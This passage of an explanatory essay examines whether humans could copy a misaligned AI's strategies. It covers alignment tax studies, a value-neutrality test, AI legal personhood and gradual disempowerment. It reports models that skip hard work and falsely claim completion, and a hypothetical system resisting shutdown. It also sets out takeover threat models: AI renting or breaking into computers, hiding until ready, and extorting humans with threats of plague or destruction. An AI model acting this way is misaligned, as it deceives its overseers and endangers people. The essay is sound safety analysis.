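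The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Another study found that networks of hacked computers rarely had more than a few thousand machines working at once. A network of 3,500 machines would support only 120 copies. Sotala also cites estimates that a detailed simulation of a human brain would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second. Even at the low end of that range, all 350,000 machines together couldn't run one such simulation at human speed. An AI system could avoid this limit by buying hardware legally, but it would need the money and would have to compete with other buyers.

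## Can humans gain the same power through AI systems that work for them?

The usual reply to worries about AI systems' special advantages is that humans with aligned AI systems would have the same advantages. The human groups in the symmetry argument would then consist of people and their AI systems.

The reply assumes that the aligned system is about as capable as the misaligned one. It also assumes that the aligned system can serve its users' many goals as well as the misaligned one serves its single goal, while the users remain in charge.

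### Knowing a strategy and carrying it out

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Xu gives two conditions for copying an AI system's strategy. Humans must be able to understand the strategy, and they must be able to execute it themselves. In his hedge fund example, the original fund might fail the first condition because its competitor hides its methods, and the second because the competitor makes its money with a machine learning model that the original fund has no engineers to build.

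More information can make up for less skill, and vice versa. If the fund learns only that its competitor is training a large model, it still needs engineers to copy the model. But if it gets the competitor's source code and exactly the same data, it can run the program without them. A very skilled fund needs much less information. It might keep up with only the instruction to do whatever makes the most money, because it can work out the rest.

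An aligned AI system would put humans in the position of the skilled fund. Xu's other example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which searches through far more sequences of moves than a person can. A person can't learn to do that search in her head by studying AlphaGo's games, but she could run a similar program. Christiano explained in the comments on his post that an aligned system would look for strategies using the same procedure as its rival. Secrecy would then be less of an obstacle, since a fund that can do equally good research doesn't need to see its competitor's trades.

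If people can't trust their own AI systems, they have to rely more on detailed knowledge. Xu suggests that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, can be seen as a way to get this knowledge. If researchers understood a system's strategies well enough, humans could use those strategies for their own ends, as the fund could use its competitor's source code.

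### The alignment tax

Christiano thinks failed alignment is the most important way copying could fail. Suppose every capable AI system inevitably wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is a good plan for someone who wants paperclips, but people who want other things can't copy that plan. He added in the comments that knowing how to align AI systems might not be enough, because some people could still give their resources to a misaligned system that seemed like a good idea.

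The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans with 99% of the world's resources would probably keep them if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. But he wasn't sure how a misaligned system would come to hold the other 1% in that world. He worried more that people would fail to solve alignment and use AI systems anyway, in which case he expected misaligned systems to get most of the resources.

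Alignment could also succeed at a price. The alignment tax is the extra cost, or loss of capability, that comes with making an AI system aligned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training,

where the score comes from a set of general tests. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly before the training and 74% afterwards, the tax is 6 percentage points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the trouble of putting a safety method into practice, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax.

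In the standard case, humans could easily bear such a tax once, but not a lasting tax on growth. If the misaligned system's holdings grew by 20% a year and the tax reduced the growth of humanity's holdings to 18%, the system would catch up after about 270 years.

Experiments have produced very different estimates of the tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training one model on a set of safety examples reduced its average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 7%. Another set, DirectRefusal, made the model safer than the first set did but reduced its accuracy by about 31%.

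Much of this loss may be avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a main cause was safety examples that didn't resemble what the model would normally write. Adapting the DirectRefusal examples to the model made its average reasoning accuracy 30.2% higher than after ordinary training. Ten examples were enough to get it to refuse harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* added artificial text to a model's early training data to improve its alignment, and reported only a marginal effect on its general capabilities.

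An average score can hide a large loss on one kind of task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model to prefer some answers to others on tasks involving financial filings. Its score fell by 0.55 points on extracting information and 3.52 points on a task in the JSON data format, but by 30 points on a routing task. The result comes from one model and three tasks, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

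Researchers disagree about whether a tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss of general performance, and notes that attempts to reduce the loss still left a slight one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but doesn't justify assuming that some loss is unavoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts the tax as zero if a model reasons at least as well after safety training as before, and proposes a training method intended to achieve this.

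The tax seems to depend heavily on the training method, which is encouraging for Christiano's side. But many of these experiments measured the tax for training models to refuse harmful requests. A model could refuse to explain how to make a bomb and still have goals that its users don't share. The tax for alignment in Christiano's sense might be much higher or much lower.

### Hubinger's test

An AI system can try to do everything its users want but be much better at some tasks than others. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thinks copying can fail for this reason even if the system is aligned. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, he calls an optimisation procedure value-neutral if it doesn't favour some goals over others. If people with many different goals each got a copy of such a procedure, their relative influence should stay the same.

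Hubinger later proposed a more formal test, which builds on a definition of optimisation power by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It works as follows.

1. Give every action the system could take a probability, with simpler actions more likely.
2. Choose a goal and rank the actions by how well they serve it.
3. Imagine a device that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the actions, known as a quantilizer. If *q* is 1/10, it picks from the best tenth.
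4. Find the *q* at which the quantilizer serves the goal as well, on average, as the AI system does.
5. The system's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q.

A system that does as well as random picks from the best eighth of actions has 3 bits of optimisation power, and each further bit halves that fraction. Changing the units of a goal's scores doesn't affect the result, so this measure avoids one of the problems with POWER. It also allows a fair comparison between easy and difficult goals, because it measures how good the system's choices are relative to the other available choices.

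To apply the test, we repeat these steps for every goal that people might want to give the system and calculate the standard deviation of the results. If the standard deviation is small, the system serves all of these goals about equally well, and Hubinger calls it compatible with strategy-stealing.

His example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who presumably wants the company to make money but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose his AI system's plans for making money are as good as random picks from the best millionth of all plans, but its plans for improving the world are only as good as random picks from the best quarter. The system has about 20 bits of optimisation power for the first goal and 2 for the second, so the average is 11 bits and the standard deviation is 9. A system with 11 bits for each goal would have the same average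 but a standard deviation of 0.

The first system tries to do whatever Pichai asks. Because it earns so much, he may give it more and more influence without realising that his other goals are being neglected. Even if he does realise, competition from companies with similar systems may leave him little choice. Humans would still own the company, but most of its resources would serve whichever of their goals AI systems could pursue most easily.

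A low standard deviation isn't enough to make a system competitive. A system that was equally bad at everything would have one, but its users would still lose to a capable misaligned system.

The test also needs to correct for the complexity of the goals. Simpler actions have higher probabilities, and an action that serves a complicated goal is usually less likely because it has to include a description of that goal. A system can therefore score higher just because its goal is complicated. Suppose the same planning method contributes 10 bits whatever the goal, but one goal takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 25. The scores would be 15 and 35 bits, with a standard deviation of 10, although the method works equally well for both. A commenter proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. Subtracting that length in this example leaves 10 bits for each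 goal.

Some goals are impossible for any system to achieve. A commenter on Hubinger's earlier post gave the example of one person who wants paperclips and another who wants perpetual motion machines. Even a neutral procedure would help only the first person. In the later test, every action is equally useless for making perpetual motion machines, so every value of *q* gives the same result and the score is undefined.

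Shah asked why people couldn't just tell a system not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. Pichai, for example, could limit how aggressively his system pursued profit. That might protect his other goals if he had no serious rivals, but it would slow his company's growth if his competitors set no such limit.

### Are measurable goals easier to serve?

Current AI systems are much better at some tasks whose results are easy to check. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that time horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's own tasks. He had expected them to be about 4 times longer. His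 estimates are informal and based partly on his own experiments.

Ease of checking explains only part of the difference in how well AI systems do on different tasks. It helps because developers can train a model on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and the model can test its own work and keep fixing it until it passes. Greenblatt's system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two large software projects. But on an AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

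Later in 2026, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* described newer models that could translate a large program into another programming language in a week but still struggled with original research. This unevenness can also affect who benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems tend to perform worse in languages other than English, so the same system may give an English speaker more power than a Swahili speaker.

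Training for a measurable goal can also damage a goal that nobody is measuring. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from their choices. With one training method, simulated readers preferred one model's social media posts to those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, but the proportion of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across the two models, two training methods and five types of harmful content, such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

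The two exceptions were the other model's social media posts, in which disinformation became less common. Many of the increases were small. Misleading pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% of that model's sales pitches, while real people preferred the pitches it wrote after training in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou found that harmful behaviour increased even though they had told the models to be truthful. This is close to what Hubinger feared for Pichai, since the models got better at winning an audience and usually became less honest.

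Such failures are hard to correct if the AI system also makes its work look better than it is. Xu suggests that AI systems might by default be better at convincing humans that they have done what was wanted than at doing it. Greenblatt reports something similar in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026. When he gave Anthropic's models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large, vaguely specified tasks, they often skipped difficult parts and then claimed to have finished. If he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't.

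He thinks this comes from training that rewards apparent success, and doesn't see it as evidence of a coherent plan to deceive anyone. His experience is unusual because he gives the models very difficult tasks and lets them work alone for long periods. He estimated about a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem within a year, but thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

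People could use a second AI system to check the first. Greenblatt found that this helped on fairly simple tasks, but that the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading account of the work, even when he had told it to look for that kind of cheating. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI systems may miss the same errors. In their economic model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Companies then have a growing incentive to use unchecked work, some of which meets its measurable targets but not their purpose.

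Today's difficulties may also be easier than later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that humans can usually check what current models have done and correct the problems they find. With systems smarter than their overseers, humans may no longer be able to tell whether there is a problem.

### Can a system that defers to its user keep up?

Wei Dai doubted that a system which respects its user's wishes could keep up with one that plans freely for its own goal, which led to a long exchange with Christiano. Dai saw a tension between competitiveness and corrigibility, which roughly means that a system accepts correction and leaves its user in control. If such a system went along with its user's mistakes, misaligned systems could take advantage of them.

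Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realise that some resource, such as a technology that takes years to develop, was valuable. Christiano answered that if the user expected other systems' resources to be more useful than her own, her system would serve her better by doing what those systems did. Dai replied that if he were playing chess against a superhuman AI, he might see that it was getting into better positions, but he could respond only by handing all his decisions to an AI of his own that played directly to win.

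But the user's present wish can be much broader than a wish about the next move. In Christiano's example, the user asks the system to make money and ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than to start a car company. A chess player could ask her program to win and let it choose the moves. Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described systems that learned far narrower wishes, such as to arrange an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the systems would be safe and broad ones to argue that they would be competitive.

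Christiano said he had meant those narrower designs as steps in training a more capable system. He also explained that by "preferences" he usually meant preferences on reflection, which are roughly what a person would want after some ideal process of thinking it over. These may differ from what she would say if asked now. He argued that he had to mean this because people can't always tell whether they are in control. If a system only had to make its user feel in control, it could do that by deceiving her.

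The AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether a system that served short-term preferences would give people junk food, since they like the taste. Christiano replied that people also judge the near future by its later consequences. The short-term preferences he had in mind were mostly about control, knowledge and resources, so a system that served them could still plan far ahead.

Dai then pointed out that such a system might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it concluded that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Yet the original purpose of corrigibility was to make sure that she could always switch it off. Christiano accepted that people's preferences on reflection might favour a system that wasn't corrigible, but suggested that we might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a precaution. That would protect the user if the system had misjudged her, but if it was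 right, she would lose whatever it could have gained for her by continuing.

By the end, Dai understood Christiano's position better but still doubted that such a system would be easy to make safe. It would have to identify the right person and correctly predict how that person would reflect. It might correctly detect that she wanted to be able to switch it off, yet wrongly predict that she would change her mind after thinking about it. Christiano agreed that the system still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that getting this wrong seemed like the main way to fail. If Greenblatt is right about which faults will last, it would be bad to have to rely on AI systems for this, because a prediction of what someone would want after ideal reflection is extremely hard to check.

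## What means of power do humans have that AI systems lack?

Humans own nearly everything, make the laws and command the people who enforce them. AI systems can have difficulty acquiring these means of power. A misaligned AI system might think much faster than any human and still be unable to open a bank account in its own name. An AI system that lacks these means has to work through someone who has them or manage without them.

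### Property, force and hardware

Ownership depends mostly on what other people will do. If a stranger moves into a woman's warehouse, she doesn't have to be stronger than he is to get him out. She can go to court, the judge can order him to leave, and the police will remove him if he refuses. If an AI system earned a million dollars and its developer took the money, the system couldn't sue. It could ask a sympathetic human to hold the money instead, but it would have no legal remedy if that person kept it.

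Police and armies usually settle disputes that the courts can't, and humans control them as long as their members are human and follow orders from human governments. To use such force, an AI system would have to persuade or bribe officials, hire people who didn't know whom they were working for, or take control of weapons that run on software. This human advantage therefore shrinks as armies automate.

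Humans also physically possess the computers that AI systems run on. The owner of a data centre can cut its power without first having to persuade anyone or win a lawsuit. To avoid depending on its developer, an AI system would have to rent computers in somebody else's name or break into them. But the owner must first notice that something is wrong, and a hospital that relies on the system may be reluctant to switch it off.

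Many of these advantages come from humans being there first. Humans already own the land, so a newcomer has to buy it at a price the owner will accept. Humans also train AI systems and decide which ones to run before those systems can influence anything. Being first helps explain why humans hold 99% of the resources in the standard case.

### AI systems in US law

An AI system in the United States can't own property or make a contract in its own right. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that US law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities with their own rights and duties. A company is a legal person even though it isn't human, so it can own a building and sign a lease. Software can negotiate terms and place orders, but any resulting contract is between the people or companies using it.

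Four states have also banned AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's law, summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. These bans have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) noted in June that no such law had an expiry date, and that the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, was challenging Utah's in court.

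Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar bans. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from becoming legal persons. A Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that a Kentucky state representative had proposed preventing people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

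California has made a similar change to civil cases. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This gives developers and users a reason to keep their systems under control.

### Acting through a company

The four state bans leave open whether an AI system can run a company, which is itself a legal person. An AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees for Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes the shop as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own. An agent in Luna's position can direct a business without owning any of it.

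Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered, may go further. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), published in July, describes a plan for a new kind of company with an AI agent as its manager. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Nay had argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez said that an agent could perhaps buy companies but probably couldn't start a limited liability company in Delaware, because the state's rules involve humans at various points.

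A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company" and a supervised programme for testing it. According to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, the new company could own assets and file lawsuits. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to do this or used the company to break the law or commit fraud. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

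Critics have focused on liability. The chair of the US House oversight committee wrote to Delaware's governor in October, concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) also quotes a state representative who thinks the plan would encourage the use of riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the plan is meant to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

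Claudio Zucca argues that a funding requirement may not be enough, because new AI companies would cost almost nothing to create (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). A company with $10 million that causes $8 million of damage can pay in full. But if its owner had split it into 100 companies with $100,000 each, and one of them had caused the damage, the victims could recover only $100,000 from that company. Zucca adds that many such companies might run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

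The Delaware plan wouldn't by itself transfer wealth from humans to AI systems, because the company would still have a human or corporate member. But an agent whose owner paid little attention could do much of what a legal person can do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) see companies without humans as part of a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. They recommend that the law require human control over AI systems and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions.

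### Stopping instead of copying

Control of law and force gives humans another option. Christiano has pointed out that a majority doesn't need to copy a minority if it can stop the minority from acting. If most of a town's cafés dislike a rival opening at six, they can ask the council to regulate opening hours.

Stopping an AI system can take less knowledge and skill than copying what it does. Humans can freeze its accounts or cut off its electricity without understanding how it makes money. They can also stop a strategy they would never want to copy, such as one that would poison the air.

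Governments might not have to stop the system completely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI system triples its resources every year while humans double theirs. If governments took away a third of its holdings at the end of each year, those holdings would also double, and its share would stay at 1%. Governments would have to know what the system owned and be able to seize it, but they wouldn't have to know how it had tripled its resources.

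However, although ninety-nine human groups can each copy the AI system without consulting the others, they may need nearly everyone's agreement to stop it, because it can move to wherever people let it operate.

Suppose there are 100 countries, and any country that hosts the system earns $10 billion but causes $100 billion of harm, spread evenly across all 100. The host bears only $1 billion of the harm, so its net gain is $9 billion. If every country hosts the system, each earns $10 billion and suffers $100 billion of harm. A treaty could prevent this if the other countries could detect a breach and impose a penalty of more than $9 billion.

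Fewer countries would have to agree to stop an AI system if only a few had the necessary computers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that coordination will be fairly easy, partly because only a few states and companies lead in AI, and partly because truthful AI systems could help them reach agreements. But if humans hadn't solved alignment, they would lack that help when they most needed to stop a system.

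Humans must also agree that a system is dangerous while they can still overpower it. At the same growth rates, a ten-year delay would raise its share from 1% to about 37%. A system that hid its goals could cause such a delay even if every government was willing to act.

### Does human power depend on human labour?

A judge's order has no effect unless someone carries it out, and so far that someone has nearly always been a person, who could refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans will lose much of their influence over institutions once those institutions no longer need them.

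Kulveit and colleagues note that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also have to look after people because they depend on human work. A king who starves his peasants, for example, has nobody to bring in the harvest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history needed people, so people kept some influence, and a regime that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse.

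In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies pay people to work, and people use much of the money to buy what they want. If AI systems did the work instead, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to give its citizens a say.

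Losses in one area could make losses in another harder to reverse. A company that profited from replacing its workers could spend some of the profit lobbying against a law to protect them. Businesses that insisted on human decisions might lose customers to faster rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose nearly all their influence this way even if no AI system deliberately sought power.

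They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, much as in Bales's Milky Way example. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems can pay more for land, energy and raw materials.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people can lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, the income from their work goes to the humans who own the capital. Competition gives these owners a reason to let AI systems run their businesses, but no obvious reason to give the businesses away. The author therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, and guesses that this or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though technical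 alignment has been solved.

Other critics made a similar point in online comments. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and they could ask AI advisers whether a proposed change would make them lose control. Aligned and wise advisers would warn them if it would. The critics don't think this requires much cooperation, because each person has a selfish reason to ask. If a few organisations ignored the warnings, everyone else could take legal action against them.

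One of the paper's authors answered that owners already have little idea what their companies are doing. He also thought competition would cause much of the harm, rather than any single bad decision. A chief executive can close a harmful department, but if all her competitors keep theirs, closing it may ruin her company without helping anyone.

Another defender of the paper described a contest between two teams of humans and AI systems in which only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI systems to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans remain in charge. The defender expected Team A to win and its humans to lose control. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. If they can, Team B may end up with a somewhat smaller share but still control what it has.

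The critics also distinguish between making decisions and owning the proceeds. The bakery owner can let a machine choose the recipes, prices and suppliers, as long as she still gets the profits and can replace the machine. This is a good answer if the machine reports the profits honestly and a court would take her side if it didn't. It is much weaker if the court also relies on AI systems that she can't check. The critics assume alignment works well enough to prevent this, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough.

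### Would legal rights for AI systems make humans safer?

One critic of the paper argued that humans would be protected as long as society didn't give AI systems strong property rights before aligning them. The author who replied expected this safeguard to fail first, as AI systems gained more control in practice without a change in the law. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, by contrast, argue that humans should deliberately grant AI systems some rights for the sake of human safety.

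Salib and Goldstein think that humans and misaligned AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Humans have a reason to switch off a system whose goals they don't share, and the system has a reason to disempower them before they can. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the dilemma, with the humans' payoff first.

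| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI system has the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would lose all later trades if they went to war. Suppose trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. All the trade together is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 to each side. This raises the payoff from lasting peace from 3 to 5, while the payoff from a surprise attack stays at 4. Salib and Goldstein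 think that giving AI systems only a right against needless harm would have little effect, because it wouldn't create any trade for the two sides to lose.

Even with trade, a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Peace is now stable in this example, but so is war, so each side still needs a reason to expect peace. Enforceable contracts may help, because an AI system has little reason to value future payments if humans can cancel them at will.

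The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. If trade were worth only 0.05 a year to the AI system, peace would be worth 3.5 to it, and it would do better to attack for 4. The value of trade could fall that low if machines did every job better than people. Defenders of peaceful coexistence reply that humans could trade their land and investments, much as retired people live on their savings. But a powerful enough AI system might do better to take the land than to trade for it.

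AI Frontiers describes advantages and risks of giving AI systems legal rights. If an AI system owned money and needed computers, a court could deter it from breaking the law with fines or limits on its access to computing power. But the system could also use its rights to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, though AI Frontiers adds that a powerful enough system might do this without legal status. Fines would deter a system less if it could hide its wealth in many small companies, as in Zucca's argument.

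In the earlier example of living costs, a human's capital grew by 4% a year and an AI system's by 9%. At these rates, if AI systems could keep their earnings and started with 1% of all capital, they would own as much as humans after about 98 years. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that humans could tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. In this example, a 50% tax would cut the growth of their capital from 9% to 4%, so their share would stop rising even if humans saved none of the revenue. But AI systems that could own property could also spend money on getting the tax repealed.

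## When does the same strategy have different effects for humans and for AI systems?

Even if humans can do everything a misaligned AI system can do, they might gain nothing by copying its strategy. For example, both may be able to cause human extinction, but Xu points out in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* that an AI system's power might increase if all humans were dead, while humanity's would not.

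Taylor's theorems don't cover this case because she assumes that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Real actions often don't work this way. Suppose a rice grower and a goat farmer share a valley, and each can just as easily open a sluice gate that floods it. Whoever opens the gate, the flood gives the rice grower a bigger paddy and ruins the goat farmer by drowning his herd.

Whether humans can copy a strategy also depends on how we describe it. Humans have no use for a strategy of killing all humans, but they can copy the more general strategy of eliminating the opponent, by shutting down every misaligned AI system. Success would raise humanity's share only from 99% to 100%, while the AI system's share could rise from 1% to 100% if it could use whatever the humans left behind. Humans would also have to find every copy of the system, whereas the system would have little trouble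 finding most humans.

One commenter on Christiano's post compared the situation to a duel between two gunmen with equally fast reactions. If one of them doesn't realise that he should shoot first until the other has drawn, copying won't save him. As in Hex, he did have an equally good strategy, which was to shoot first. But humans could use that strategy only if they knew they were in a duel, and an AI system with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide until it was ready. The commenter guessed that current technology favours attackers so much that a hostile group with just 0.25% of the resources would probably win. If that guess is even roughly right, owning 99% of the resources is poor protection against a surprise attack.

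### Who is more fragile?

People need food, air and working bodies. Christiano worried that an AI system that cared only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on. Humans couldn't usefully make the same threat, because software doesn't get sick or need food. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith similarly listed the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible disadvantage of good values.

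An aligned AI system also needs its user alive because she is its source of instructions. "Do what this woman wants" is a simple instruction as long as she is there to ask. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, can store its goal in many places. (An attacker could also leave her alive and change what she wants, which is a separate problem.) Christiano suggested that, as a last resort, humans might go into cold storage and have their AI systems revive them later. He thought this was workable and almost certainly wouldn't be necessary, but that most people would be very unhappy if it were.

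Machines are fragile in other ways. Christiano noted that values held in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, and that this may be a bigger or smaller liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems. An AI system needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and factories that make new chips, and people still do much of the work that keeps these going. If everyone died tomorrow, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the data centres. Losing every data centre would disrupt hospitals, banks and food suppliers so badly that many people might die, but humanity would almost certainly survive, since people lived without data centres for nearly all of history.

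AI systems currently need humans more than humans need AI systems. An AI system that wanted lasting power would have little to gain from human extinction until machines could mine, build and repair everything it ran on. But this dependence protects humans less than it seems to. A plague that killed a tenth of the population might leave plenty of engineers to keep the data centres open, so an AI system could threaten to cause one without endangering itself. The protection also weakens as robots take over maintenance. A stored copy of an AI system could even survive a ten-year power cut if somebody eventually switched it back on, while a person can't go without food for ten weeks.

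Humans could pay to make themselves less fragile, for instance by stockpiling food and vaccines. With 99% of the world's resources, they could spend up to $99 on defence for every dollar the AI system spent on attack. A one-time expense of 5% of their resources would reduce their share only from 99% to about 98.9%. Fragility becomes a serious problem if defence costs more than 99 times as much as attack, or if the expense recurs every year and slows humanity's growth.

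### A bargain under threat

An AI system could also benefit from human fragility without hurting anyone, if people gave in to its threats. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority cannot copy this strategy. Christiano had no strong view about how serious the problem was.

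A standard model of bargaining shows why the minority might get its half. John Nash, who found the Hex proof, also proposed a rule for predicting or choosing the terms of a deal. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If humans get a share *x* and the AI system gets the rest, *x* maximises

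(x − h)(1 − x − a),

where *h* is what humans would have without a deal and *a* is what the AI system would have. The answer is

x = (1 + h − a)/2.

In other words, each side first gets what it would have had anyway, and they split the rest equally. This assumes that each side values every extra percentage point the same. The formula gives these results for different kinds of failure.

| What happens if there is no deal | Humans have | The AI system has | Human share under the deal |
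|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep what they have | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Nothing survives | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Only the humans survive, with what they have | 99% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Only the AI system survives, with its 1% | 0 | 1% | 49.5% |
| Only the AI system survives, with half of everything | 0 | 50% | 25% |

If neither side can make threats and there is nothing to gain from a deal, humans keep their 99%. If the AI system can credibly threaten to destroy everything, they lose nearly half of the total. Making the same threat in return doesn't help, because both disagreement points are already zero. Humans would do much better if they could disable the AI system before it could act, which would put them in the third row. The last two rows show that fragility can make things worse for humans, because a plague might leave them with nothing and the AI system with something.

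A threat can work even if it is probably a bluff. Suppose humans think that failed talks have a 10% chance of ending in total destruction, and that otherwise both sides will keep what they have. The formula then gives them about 94%, five percentage points less than without the threat.

Making such a threat can be rational for the AI system, even though it would lose its own 1% by carrying it out, because it is risking one percentage point for the chance to gain 49. If it cares only about its expected share, the threat is worth making unless the chance that humans will refuse is above 98%. If humans used the same threat to demand nearly all of the AI system's 1%, they would be risking 99 points to gain one, so the threat would be worth making only if the chance of refusal was below 1%. The threat is therefore a much better bet for the AI system than for humans, even if both can make it and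 have the same attitude to risk.

Humans could try to convince the AI system that they will never give in. If it believed them, it would have nothing to gain from the threat and 1% to lose. But once the threat is in place, giving up half the world is better for humans than losing all of it, and both sides know this. An AI system that could make a take-it-or-leave-it demand might ask for almost everything, because people would rather keep 1% than die. The Nash solution assumes that neither side can do this, so humans could end up with much more or much less than its even split.

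### How many parties are the humans?

The even split treats humanity as a single party, but the symmetry argument divides it into 99. Suppose 99 human groups bargain separately, any of the 100 parties can block a deal, and everyone loses everything without one. The Nash solution now maximises the product of all 100 shares. If the human groups divide their total *x* equally, that product is proportional to

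x⁹⁹(1 − x).

We can find the peak by taking the logarithm, 99 log x + log(1 − x), and setting its slope to zero. This gives 99/x = 1/(1 − x), so x = 0.99. Changing only the number of parties brings the humans' share back to 99%, even though the AI system can still destroy everything.

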